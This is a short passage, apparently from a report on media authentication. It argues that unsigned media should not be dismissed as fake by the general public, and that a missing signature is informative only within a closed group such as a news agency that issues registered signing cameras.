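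*Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends more research and public education so that people don't dismiss genuine media just because it has no signed record. That mistake would most help people who have been filmed doing something wrong. If the public came to expect a signed record with every real video, a politician could dismiss an embarrassing video by pointing out that it has none.

A missing signature can still be informative within a small group. A news agency could give its photographers signing cameras, register each camera and require the photographers to send the original files. Almost all their genuine photos would then have a signature, as in the last row of the table, and an unsigned picture under a staff photographer's name would be a good reason to check with the photographer. The agency couldn't apply the same rule to a passer-by who filmed the bridge.
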